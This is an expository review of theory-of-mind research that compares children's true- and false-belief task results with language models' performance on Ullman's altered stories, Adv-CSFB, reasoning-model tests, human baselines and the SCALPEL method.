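When Maxi returns in a false-belief story, he cannot see the chocolate, so by the two rules he will look in the wrong cupboard, which happens to be where he left it.

In the true-belief control, Maxi watches the chocolate being moved to the green cupboard before he leaves. When he returns, he cannot see it because the cupboard door is shut. A child using the rules attributes no lasting memory to him, treats his return as a new situation, and again predicts that he will look in the wrong cupboard. This reasoning is cruder than the absence rule, which gives the right answer here because Maxi was present for the move. Three-year-olds also answer correctly, because they name the chocolate's real location.

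The theory also predicts that children should do better if Maxi never leaves, because nothing then prompts them to apply the rules again. The pooled results mostly support this. With a plainly worded question and no reminder of what Maxi had seen, accuracy was about 94% when he stayed or had not yet come back and 78% when he had returned. When children were reminded just before the question that he had seen the move, nearly all answered correctly. In the 41 sets of results where the theory predicted no dip, age made no detectable difference.

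Adding a third hiding place makes the test more direct, because "he will be wrong" no longer identifies a single location. Fabricius and Khalil (2003) added an irrelevant third option, and Hedger and Fabricius report that many five- and six-year-olds who passed standard false-belief tasks failed this version by choosing it. Perner and Horn (2003) used a simpler procedure and concluded that the theory was wrong, but Fabricius and his colleagues dispute their results.

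If the theory is right, children must pass both a false-belief task and a true-belief control to show that they understand belief. By this criterion and a similar one based on how children explained their answers, 29% of four-and-a-half-year-olds in the 2010 studies reasoned about beliefs, as did 44% of five-and-a-half-year-olds and 64% of six-and-a-half-year-olds.

### A question that seems too easy

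Rakoczy and his co-authors think the children understand belief well enough but are misled by the question. Their explanation is pragmatic, meaning it concerns how listeners infer a speaker's intent from the situation as well as the words. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, imagine three people looking at a cat, one of whom asks another what the third believes it is. The person asked would suspect a catch, such as the cat being a robot or the third person having forgotten her glasses.

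In a true-belief control, everyone has watched the object move. People usually ask what someone believes only when that person might be mistaken, so a child asked what a character believes suspects a trick and rejects the obvious answer. Three-year-olds avoid this error because they take the question literally, and ten-year-olds because they are used to adults at school asking questions they already know the answers to.

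A single word in the test question may make children more likely to suspect a trick. In Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's standard control, the protagonist stayed on the scene after the move. Perceptual access reasoning should not have caused trouble there, so Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy counted the failures against that theory. Fabricius and colleagues then learned from Rakoczy that the German question had asked where she would look *first*, a word missing from the English article that hints the search will fail. In an earlier experiment by Rai and Mitchell, five-year-olds' accuracy was 25% with a "look first" question and about 85% without "first". Fabricius and colleagues think the word triggers perceptual access reasoning, but its hint would also fit a pragmatic explanation, so this result does little to separate the two.

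Attempts to make the question less odd have had mixed results. In the experiments by Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, children did better under some conditions when the experimenter warned them that "baby questions" were coming. They still failed when someone who didn't know the answer asked the question, and when the protagonist's belief changed during the story. In a version without questions, the child had to find a sticker after a helper pointed to one of two boxes. Children did well from age four when the helper's belief was true, but they could have succeeded by simply following her. When her belief was false, the four-year-olds did worse than chance, as they would if they were following her.

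The best evidence for the pragmatic explanation comes from the two-character experiment described earlier, in which most children who had passed a false-belief test answered correctly about both characters. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested 165 children aged four to seven, of whom 117 passed the false-belief test. Each child got one of four versions of the true-belief control. Among the 117, those who got the standard version were right only 20% of the time. Adding a second character who missed the move gave the experimenter a reason to ask the question, and accuracy rose above chance, even when the protagonist left and returned and the question contained "first". Perceptual access reasoning should give the same answer for both characters, since neither can see the object on returning.

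Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. In his reanalysis, four-and-a-half-year-olds were right about the true belief 55% of the time, no better than guessing, against 90% for those aged seven and a half. Rakoczy and Schidelko object that his figures include children who had failed the initial test. Among those who had passed it, every age group was right at least 75% of the time. This restriction makes sense because the puzzle is about children who pass false-belief tasks, but it leaves very small groups. Spread over four conditions and four years of age, 117 children come to about seven in each group. Rakoczy and Schidelko allow for a compromise, in which children can attribute beliefs but sometimes fall back on the simpler rules.

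### When a model fails a control

Suppose a model correctly predicts that John will look for the cat in the basket in the false-belief story, but makes the same prediction when he has watched Mark put the cat in the box. If the model follows a rule like "did not see, so will be wrong", its correct answer to the false-belief story is no evidence that it tracks beliefs. If it failed the control because of the wording, that correct answer may still reflect belief tracking, and the control result understates the model's ability.

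The pragmatic explanation doesn't apply directly to a language model, which need not suspect the experimenter of anything, but training text could plausibly produce a similar effect. People seldom write about where someone will look for an object unless that person is about to look in the wrong place, so a sentence beginning "John will look for the cat in the" may itself make the wrong place a more likely continuation. Kosinski uses unfinished sentences instead of classroom questions, but this does not remove the association.

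The experiments with children suggest how to tell the explanations apart. A tester could add a second character, Anna, who leaves with John before the move. Mark phones John but not Anna, and the model must predict where each will look. Neither has seen the cat in the box, so the rule "did not see, so will be wrong" and the absence rule both predict that John and Anna will look in the basket. A model that tracks what they know should predict the box for John and the basket for Anna. If the model gets both right after failing the ordinary control with the phone call, the missing contrast probably caused the earlier failure. Adding an empty drawer would also help, since a model that predicts only that Anna will be wrong has no basis for choosing the basket over the drawer. Testers can also reset the model between the two questions, which they can't do with a child.

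Children's failures on true-belief controls can be explained pragmatically because children succeed once the question makes sense. Until a model does the same, failure on a control should lower confidence in its false-belief answers. The reverse pattern, passing the controls and failing the false-belief story, resembles that of a three-year-old and suggests that the model is giving the cat's actual location. Testers need to report results for the two kinds of story separately, especially since some larger models have improved on false-belief versions without improving on true-belief ones.

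A model can also fail a control because it lacks some unrelated knowledge. Kosinski compares this to an intelligence test that disadvantaged poorer children by assuming they knew what a regatta was. He suggests that GPT-3-davinci-003 may have failed Ullman's stories about transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. This explanation is much less plausible when a model fails a story in which John simply watches Mark move the cat.

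## Transparent containers, trusted testimony and other altered stories

Ullman published his altered stories in February 2023, before Kosinski had added controls to his study. He rewrote a bag story and a cat story from that study in four ways each. He tested only GPT-3.5, because it had scored highest in Kosinski's tests and he expected weaker models to fail wherever it did. Like Kosinski, he gave the model a story and the beginning of a sentence, and recorded how likely it was to continue with each word.

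### The labelled bag

Two unfinished sentences tested what Sam believes. The first, "She believes that the bag is full of", tested this directly. The second described Sam as delighted with her find and ended "She loves eating". This tests her belief indirectly, because Sam can only be delighted by what she thinks is in the bag.

| Version | What changes | Expected belief answer | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
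|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | chocolate | chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% |
| Transparent bag | The bag is "transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside" | popcorn | chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |
| Unreadable label | "Sam cannot read" and only looks at the label | not chocolate | chocolate 98%, popcorn 0% | chocolate 78%, popcorn 15% |
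| Friend's warning | A friend has told Sam that the bag has popcorn in it and to ignore the label, and Sam believes her | popcorn | chocolate 97%, popcorn 2% | chocolate 81%, popcorn 13% |
| Sam's own label | Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the "chocolate" label herself | popcorn | chocolate 87%, popcorn 10% | chocolate 63%, popcorn 35% |

On the direct sentence, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured "chocolate" in all four altered versions. On the indirect sentence, "popcorn" rose from 0% to 58% for the transparent bag, ahead of "chocolate" at 36%, and from 14% to 35% for the label Sam wrote herself. It hardly changed in the other two versions. The bag contains popcorn in all four, so a general tendency to complete the sentence with the real contents would not explain why only two shifted.

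The transparent plastic therefore had some effect on GPT-3.5, but not enough to change what it wrote about Sam's belief. A model with one stable reading of her belief would have answered both sentences the same way, and a model that ignored the plastic would not have shifted on either. A tester using only the direct sentence would have reported a clear failure instead of the narrow pass suggested by the indirect one.

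While trying out variants, Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the label whenever Sam read it at the end of the story. All four altered stories end with Sam reading the label or looking at it, so a tendency to repeat the label because it came last could explain all four failures on the direct sentence. Moving the label to the start of each story would have tested this.

He also considers a possible excuse for the model, that Sam may have forgotten the friend's warning or changed her mind, but he prefers the simpler explanation that the model is "sensitive to small irrelevant perturbations". That description fits the stray space better than it fits these stories, because the warning is highly relevant and GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer with it as without it.

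### The moved cat

Both belief sentences about the cat are fairly direct. One is about where John thinks the cat is, and the other is about where he will look for it.

| Version | What changes | Expected belief answer | "thinks that the cat is" | "will look for the cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | basket | basket 98% | basket 98% |
| Transparent containers | The basket becomes a glass chest and the box a transparent plastic box | box | chest 94%, box 0% | chest 90%, box 2% |
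| "On" instead of "in" | The cat sits on the basket and later on the box, and John looks around the room | box | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 74%, box 25% |
| Phone call | Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | box | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 94%, box 3% |
| Question about the mover | Mark comes back with John, and both sentences are about Mark | box | basket 99%, box 1% | basket 54%, box 43% |

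Ullman tried to make some of these easier by having John look carefully around the room with the transparent containers, and by having John phone Mark and ask him to move the cat, which Mark agreed to do. GPT-3.5 still got them wrong. As with the bag, the changes affected the two sentences differently. The probability of "box" as the place to look was at most 2% in the original story, but rose to 25% when the cat sat on the containers and 43% when the question was about Mark.

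The question about Mark is the most revealing of the eight because it adds nothing new to work through, and Mark's belief is as easy to work out as John's. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for both men, as it would if it were naming the place where the object isn't.

The wording of the cat stories weakens this evidence a little, because every version keeps Ullman's sentence about John not knowing what happened while he was away. With transparent containers, the sentence fits poorly with the expected answer, since John learns much of what happened as soon as he sees the cat in the other container. In the version about Mark, the wording is that *they* don't know what happened while they were away. A reader who takes this as a summary will conclude that Mark is unaware of a move he made himself, although the sentence is harmless if read strictly, because nothing happened after Mark left. Some of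 GPT-3.5's errors may come from giving this sentence too much weight, and Ullman reports no version without it.

### How much one failure counts

Ullman thinks a model that gets twenty stories right and one wrong should not pass, though it normally would. He compares it to a machine that correctly answers a hundred multiplication questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its average is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning a general method, which would also work for larger numbers.

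A little probability shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that a model that tracks beliefs gets a standard story right 95% of the time, and that a model using a shortcut does too. Twenty correct answers then do nothing to the odds between them:

(0.95 / 0.95)²⁰ = 1

Suppose also that the belief tracker gets an altered story right 90% of the time and the shortcut user only 5%. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by

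0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

Other numbers would give a different factor, but no number of successes that both models would achieve can offset a failure that mainly one of them would produce.

The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of model. A third might track beliefs but not understand transparency, as Kosinski suggested of an older model, and it would fail the transparent stories in the same way as the shortcut user. Pi and colleagues give this explanation some support, because they found that performance held up when they stated explicitly that someone looking at a transparent object recognises what is in it. But it does not explain failures on the friend's warning, the phone call or the question about Mark, which do not depend on knowing how transparent objects work. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer to the direct sentence with a probability of at least 97% in all three, so they support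 Ullman's conclusion about that model better than the glass chest does.

Ullman reports eight failures but does not list every variant he tried, so we can't tell from his results how often GPT-3.5 failed. The examples show that its success was not robust, but they leave open how far its ability extended.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that these failures would show an absence of theory of mind only if the ability were all-or-nothing, whereas cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people. This is a good objection to the strong conclusion that GPT-3.5 had nothing like theory of mind. It does not show that theory of mind produced the original successes, since a shortcut could also have produced them. Shapira and colleagues are stricter than Ullman and hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that rule, the many six-year-olds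 who pass false-belief tasks but fail the true-belief control would not have it either.

Kosinski's first version presented a dilemma: either the standard tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink their tests. Ullman replied that the models of the time did not really pass. He expected later ones to pass, perhaps even on his own variants, but argued that one could still trust the tests for children and doubt them for machines. People judge minds partly by what produces the behaviour. We can ignore a recording that wishes us a nice day when a motion detector triggers it, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same. If Ullman's position is right, no score on stories, however high, could be enough to show that a model has theory of mind.

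### The worry about publishing variants

Ullman anticipated the objection that eight handmade examples are not a systematic test. He described how someone could generate variants in bulk by altering what characters see, what trusted people tell them and whose belief the question is about. He chose not to supply a generator because developers could train a model on its output until the model had covered likely stories densely enough to pass, and researchers would still not know what it had learned. In a footnote, he apologises to future researchers because his own paper probably has this effect.

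The concern is realistic. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. They also tried to detect such exposure by comparing the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the public test questions of SocialIQa, a set about everyday social situations, with their scores on its secret ones. They found no significant difference, but consider this inconclusive because the models may have trained on similar examples. The check also did not cover false-belief stories.

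Exposure also makes later successes on Ullman's own wording hard to interpret. According to the LessWrong post *a tom test popcorn or chocolate*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed the transparent-bag story with "popcorn", while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". Claude 3 Opus may have been better at inferring what Sam can see, or the story may have been in its training data.

Keeping variants secret prevents other researchers from checking the results or measuring how often each kind of alteration causes errors. After Ullman's work, Shapira and colleagues addressed this by publishing a larger set of variants, and a group in Leiden later wrote new stories on the same principles.

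### From eight stories to 183

Shapira and colleagues built Adv-CSFB, short for "ADVersarial CommonSense with False-Belief", by applying Ullman's alterations to each of Kosinski's 40 false-belief stories where they fit. One author wrote the new versions and another checked them. Together with the originals and true-belief versions of the unexpected-contents stories, the set has 183 items, 110 about unexpected contents and 73 about unexpected transfer. Each item includes questions about both reality and the protagonist's belief.

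They tested OpenAI's models with multiple-choice questions instead of reading off probabilities, and put one worked example from another dataset before each item to show the format. The scores below are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-002, averaged over the two belief questions for unexpected transfer.

| Version of the transfer story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
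| Original false belief | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Trusted testimony | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| Question about the other person | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 was much better at using what one character tells another than GPT-3.5 had been in Ullman's test. It was also right about the character who moved the object more than half the time. But it never gave the expected answer on the two versions in which the protagonist could see the object. Repeating the tests produced similar results, so these failures were not due to chance. Some of the zero scores might be due to the multiple-choice format, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above", which the format cannot accept as correct. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded on the transparent items after they added a line saying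 that the character can see through the container, which suggests that it could use this fact but did not infer it.

The older model may have scored higher because it leaned towards naming the object's real location, which is a simpler explanation than OpenAI's models getting worse at theory of mind. In all of Ullman's alterations except the unreadable label, the expected belief answer is the same as the reality answer, so a model that always names the real location passes every altered transfer story and fails every original. The older model did worse on the originals and better on most of the alterations, which fits this tendency. GPT-4 may have moved away from naming the real location and towards the familiar false-belief pattern.

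Overall scores don't show this reversal, in which one model scored zero where the other got two-thirds right. Across all of Adv-CSFB, GPT-4 answered 75% of individual questions correctly and text-davinci-002 answered 76%. When every answer about a story had to be right, the scores were 57% and 53%.

In the contents stories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than earlier models on the original false-belief items, but worse when the protagonist had written the label or could not read it. Nearly all the models from text-davinci-002 onwards did well on the true-belief versions, in which the label is correct.

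### Boring stories and details that seem to matter

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, the first of which is reporting bias, people's tendency to write about surprising events and leave out obvious ones. People have little reason to write a story in which someone sees a cat in a glass box and walks up to it, so a model trained on text may lean towards predicting that the person will look in the wrong place.

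Reporting bias alone predicts too many failures. A correctly labelled bottle of beer is as unremarkable as a transparent one, yet the models did well on the true-belief items. If they did so by repeating the contents mentioned last, as Shapira and colleagues suspect, reporting bias may be present in both kinds of story, but the order of mention hides it in the true-belief ones.

The second explanation is that after a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and be helpful, which may lead it to treat every detail in a prompt as important. The model would then give weight to a "chocolate" label in a story even though Sam cannot read. The same could apply to the sentence in the cat story about John not knowing what happened.

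But a model that gives weight to every detail ought to give weight to "transparent" as well. A cooperative reader should realise that nobody mentions that a bag is transparent unless it matters. To account for the results, the explanation needs an extra assumption about why the model gives more weight to the label than to the bag's transparency. The reason could be the label's position at the end of the story or its role in the familiar version of the test. Experiments that vary one of these at a time could separate them, but the items in Adv-CSFB were not designed for that.

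### New stories for reasoning models

Since 2023 developers have released reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of them: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with reasoning switched off. The same results appear in a bachelor thesis from August 2025, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (de Haan, 2025), so the models date from the middle of that year or earlier.

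Because Ullman's wording might have been in the training data, de Haan and colleagues wrote one new story for each of his eight principles. In three of them, Jake finds or packs a shoebox that holds children's toys but is labelled "nike shoes". In one the cardboard is see-through, in another a friend has warned him, and in the third he wrote the label himself. The story for the unreadable label instead has Jake, who cannot read, come to a road sign with Leiden to the left and Amsterdam to the right. The model has to say which way he will turn to reach Leiden. The story doesn't determine this, so a low score on that question is hard to interpret.

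The transfer stories are closer to Ullman's. Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In a second version, the flower is first on a chest and then on a suitcase, and in a third, Lin phones Adu about the move. In another version, the question is about Lin, the mover, but the table of results omits it. This is unfortunate because that version requires the least knowledge of the physical world from a model.

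Each answer earned 2 points if both it and the reasoning were correct, 1 point if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer when asked to explain it, and 0 if the reasoning was wrong. The scores below are those points halved, with one score for each of the two questions about a story.

| Alteration | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
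| See-through box | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Unreadable sign | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Friend's warning | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Jake's own label | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Transparent containers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Phone call | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

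The four reasoning models earned between 85% and 100% of the available points on all but the two versions in which the moved object is in plain view. That is a large improvement on GPT-3.5, and the stories were new. On the two plain-view versions, GPT-5 earned half the points for the transparent containers, and all the other scores were zero. GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023.

A half mark can hide a wrong answer. Without reasoning, Claude said that Jake would believe his own misleading label, because the label would "override his memory of what he put inside". Asked why, it reversed its answer and said that Jake had just packed the toys. Some questions also confused the models for reasons unrelated to belief. One was whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box. In the version with the friend's warning, R1 worked out that Jake knew about the toys, but answered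 "true" because it took his delight to be a stated fact.

### Why objects in plain view still cause trouble

de Haan and colleagues think the two failures arise because a person pictures the scene and a language model cannot. Anyone who imagines Adu walking in sees at once that the flower is sitting on the suitcase. A model has to get there through a chain of inferences about objects, positions and lines of sight, which is much harder. On this view the alterations are trivial only for readers with a visual imagination.

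The see-through shoebox story does not fit this explanation well, since all four reasoning models realised that Jake could see the toys. However, that story says that you can see what is inside, and the flower stories have no such clause. The clause may have given the models information that people would get by imagining the scene. The flower stories also keep the sentence about Adu not knowing what happened in the room while he was away. In Ullman's version, it helped that John looked around the room before the question, but in the "on" story Adu only enters.

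Claude's reasoning on the "on" story fits more than one explanation. It listed the events correctly, said "the key point" was that Adu didn't know what had happened while he was away, called the story a classic false-belief task, and concluded that he would look on the chest. It never considered what he would see on entering. de Haan and colleagues concede that this could look like a learned pattern taking over, though they still favour the explanation about picturing the scene. But the "key point" nearly copies the sentence in the story, so Claude may simply have believed what it had read. Running the flower stories without that sentence would be an easy way to test this.

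They claim more broadly that reasoning makes models more robust but doesn't give them a new kind of ability. Claude scored 100% on the five easier alterations with reasoning on and 70% with it off. This supports the claim, but the result comes from ten questions, and Claude with reasoning switched off is not the same as the model before reasoning training.

Another set of results in the same paper suggests that reasoning can also push a model in one direction. These come from Kim and colleagues, who had tested models on a reworded version of ToMi in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini allows the user to choose how much effort it puts into reasoning:

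| Effort of o3-mini | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed the same. It treated characters as mistaken more often, whether or not they were. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, scored 100% on false beliefs and 36% on true ones. But more reasoning raised o1's score on true beliefs from 37% to 49%, so the pattern is not universal. It still matches the flower result, because a model that treats too many stories as false-belief tasks will place Adu at the chest even when the flower is in front of him.

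Evidence on later models is thin. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, conclude that newer models solve many standard tests but remain brittle under simple changes, although the models they name, GPT-4o and o1-mini, are older than GPT-5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book from October, reaches the same conclusion about frontier models in general. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer a false-belief story about a violin and four containers. In 46–62% of its reasoning traces, depending on the setting, GPT-5 cited research findings about how many people choose the original container. This is natural when predicting people's answers, but testers can no longer assume that GPT-5 is meeting such a story for the first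 time. Apparently no one has published a test of Ullman's alterations, or of the Leiden versions, on models released later in 2026, so it is unknown whether the zeros for objects in plain view still hold.

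## What people answer, and which inference models miss

Ullman called his alterations trivial because he assumed anyone with a theory of mind would handle them easily. He and the researchers who extended his stories worked out the expected answers themselves, and for more than a year nobody checked those answers against what people say. If people also miss the expected answer to a story, a model's failure on it is weaker evidence that the model lacks a theory of mind.

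### Five versions and 757 people

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) ran the missing check as part of a larger comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. One of their three stories was about John and the cat. In another, Lucy leaves a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and Mia moves it to the fridge. In the last, Grace's grandmother moves the chocolate biscuits from a metal tin to a ceramic jar between Grace's visits.

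Each story had a standard version and four versions based on Ullman's alterations, for a total of 15 texts. A different group of about 50 people answered each text, so there were 757 people in all, or about 150 per version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B, an openly available model from Meta, answered each text 15 times in separate chats. In the table, "passed" means giving the expected answer.

| Version | When the character can learn of the move | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B |
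|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard false belief | never | passed | passed | passed |
| Transparent containers | after returning | mostly failed | failed | failed |
| "On" instead of "in" | after returning | mostly failed | failed | failed |
| Testimony from the mover | before returning | mostly passed | failed | failed |
| Question about the mover | while moving the object | mostly passed | not among the reported failures | passed |

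When people failed, they named the place where the character had left the object, as the models did. The transparent and "on" versions are therefore poor evidence that these models lacked something people have. The testimony version is better evidence, because people mostly passed it and all three models failed. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than people on these tasks.

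All 15 texts in the study are unexpected-transfer stories, in which an object is moved, so they do not show what people would say about Sam and her transparent popcorn bag. Pi and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as showing that people struggle with a transparent container in an unexpected-contents story, and Hu and colleagues mention it just after quoting the popcorn story.

### When the belief could change

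Strachan and colleagues noticed that in the versions people failed, those with transparent containers or with the object on top of something, the character can find out about the move only after coming back. In the testimony version and the question about the mover, the character already knows about the move before coming back.

This makes the expected answer depend on a moment the story does not specify. In the "on" version of the cat story, the access rule gives "basket" while John is opening the door and "box" once he has seen the cat. The question is "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?", which a person could reasonably take to be about his arrival. "Look for" also suggests that he hasn't found the cat yet. Someone who answers "basket" may understand John correctly and be describing the moment before he sees the cat.

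The stories' wording and readers' inattention may also explain some of the errors. Every version says that the character doesn't know what happened during the absence. That sentence cannot be the whole cause, because it fits the testimony version just as badly and people mostly passed that one. But in the "on" stories it comes right after the character looks around the room, so a reader might conclude that the character looked and still noticed nothing. Readers may also have missed the words "on" and "transparent", which are easy to skim past in a familiar kind of story, whereas the phone call takes up two sentences.

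Strachan and colleagues do not settle why people and models made errors. Both may have stuck to the familiar script or failed to consider physical facts such as transparency. Asking "After looking around the room, where does John think the cat is?" would help to separate the explanations, because it specifies the moment in the story. If most people then answered "box", their original errors would have had little to do with their grasp of belief.

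### Newer models and the same two versions

All four reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested passed the phone-call story, which people mostly pass and the 2023 models failed. Nearly all of the four models' outright failures came on the transparent and "on" transfer stories, where most people in the earlier study made the same error. By 2025, then, good models' mistakes on Ullman's transfer stories were fairly similar to people's.

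The comparison between people and the reasoning models is loose. The models read new stories about a flower, but no comparison group of people answered questions about those stories, and the models' scores on the question about the mover are missing. They also passed the see-through shoebox story, which has no counterpart in the human data. Even identical answers could have different causes. A model might copy its answer from the sentence about not knowing what happened, while a person might be thinking of the moment John walks in.

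The human results also weaken the idea that models fail these stories because they cannot picture the scene. Most people named the basket, even though they can picture a cat sitting on a box and John looks around the room in the story.

The older text-davinci-002 scored higher than GPT-4 on Shapira and colleagues' "on" stories. But if people respond to those stories as they did to Strachan and colleagues' versions, GPT-4 was closer to the usual human answer.

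### Official answers that people reject

People often disagree with the official answers in tests of social reasoning. In the study reported in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), people answered items from common AI tests, each with a single "correct" answer. Their judgements matched the official answer 68% of the time on Social IQA, which covers everyday situations, where guessing would match 33%. On a set about social support, they matched it 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper recommends using people's own responses as the standard for measuring whether AI is human-like.

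This recommendation works better for testing whether a model answers as people do than for deciding what John believes, because a majority of readers can misread a story. Human answers are evidence about whether the text supports the expected answer about John's belief, but a careful argument from the text can outweigh them.

An item from FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, shows that an official answer can go wrong even when nobody misreads the story. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there when he described it. A model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at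 least as good, because the official one is based on what Nina heard, while the question is about Collin's belief, which depends on who he thinks she is.

The example comes from a LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, which describes a rerun of part of FANToM on 2026 models. GPT-5.5 answered every belief question about a conversation correctly in 67.4% of cases, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for the graduate students who answered the original set. The students' score suggests that items as doubtful as Collin's are uncommon. The difference between 67.4% and 87.5% is approximate because the rerun sampled 174 of the 870 sets and used a language model to grade the answers.

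### Adding one sentence at a time

Even when the expected answer is sound, a wrong answer does not show which inference the model missed. To work out what Sam thinks is in the transparent bag, a reader has to infer that she can see through it, that she looks at it while reading the label, that she recognises the popcorn, and that she trusts her eyes over the label.

Pi and colleagues developed SCALPEL (Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae) to find which inference a model misses. They write one of the unstated inferences into the story and measure accuracy again. If accuracy rises, the model was probably not making that inference on its own.

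Pi and colleagues began with 14 unexpected-contents stories about transparent containers from Shapira and colleagues' set. In one, Anna finds a transparent container filled with ice cream but labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model then completes "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam", and the answer that matches Anna's belief is "ice cream". Pi and colleagues balanced which item was in the container and which was on the label. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each version of each story 20 times, at a setting that allows their output to vary, so each percentage below comes from 280 answers.

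| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
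| She reads, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

A model that guessed would be right about half the time, so scores near 20% show a strong preference for the label.

### What each comparison rules out

The two rewordings of "transparent" made no detectable difference, so an unfamiliar word was not the main problem. Pi and colleagues note that the models might still have had a poor grasp of transparency. GPT-4 had succeeded, however, when Gandhi and colleagues stated that the character can see through the container. The two results are compatible if GPT-4 needed to be told what this particular character can see, not just what anyone can see.

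Saying that Anna looks at the container raised GPT-4's accuracy from 20% to 40%. This may be because the story then mentions the container last, instead of the label. To check, Pi and colleagues had Anna look at the container before reading the label. Accuracy was 36%, so most of the gain remained even with the label last. Ullman had observed that GPT-3.5 favoured the label when Sam read it last. Given Pi and colleagues' result, position may contribute to that preference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

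The extra length, which puts more distance between the label and the question, is a poor explanation for the rise to 90%. GPT-4 scored only 27% on the version in which Anna recognises "what it says", which has the same structure and nearly the same length. However, comparing the two versions exaggerates the effect of recognising the contents, because "what it says" draws attention back to the label. GPT-4 did worse with that phrase than when Anna simply looked at the container, which suggests that the phrase made "jam" a more likely answer.

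The version with "visualises" is a fairer comparison. It mentions both Anna's mind and the inside of the container, but it does not imply that she knows what is there, because people can visualise things wrongly. Accuracy was 56%, which is 16 points above the version where she only looks and 34 points below the version with recognition, so mentioning her thoughts was not enough to raise accuracy to about 90%.

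The step from looking at the contents to recognising them therefore had the largest effect. GPT-4 improved in 13 of the 14 stories, so the result does not depend on one or two odd items. The last two versions in the table are weaker evidence than the rest, because Pi and colleagues designed them after seeing the main result. They could test these two only on GPT-4, because the version of GPT-3.5 they had used was no longer available.

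Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not rely only on superficial resemblance to familiar stories, because the sentences they added did not make the texts more like the standard test. That seems right, but the 90% needs a modest interpretation because "recognises what is inside" almost gives the answer away. The model still has to connect "what is inside" with the ice cream and ignore the label, but it no longer has to work out what Anna knows. GPT-4 could use a fact about her knowledge when it was stated in the story, but usually did not infer it from what she could see.

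### Hidden ability or missing ability

Researchers disagree about what such a failure means. Some think the altered story adds difficulties unrelated to theory of mind, which hide an ability the model has. Others think the missing step is part of theory of mind, so a model that leaves it out has a gap in the ability itself.

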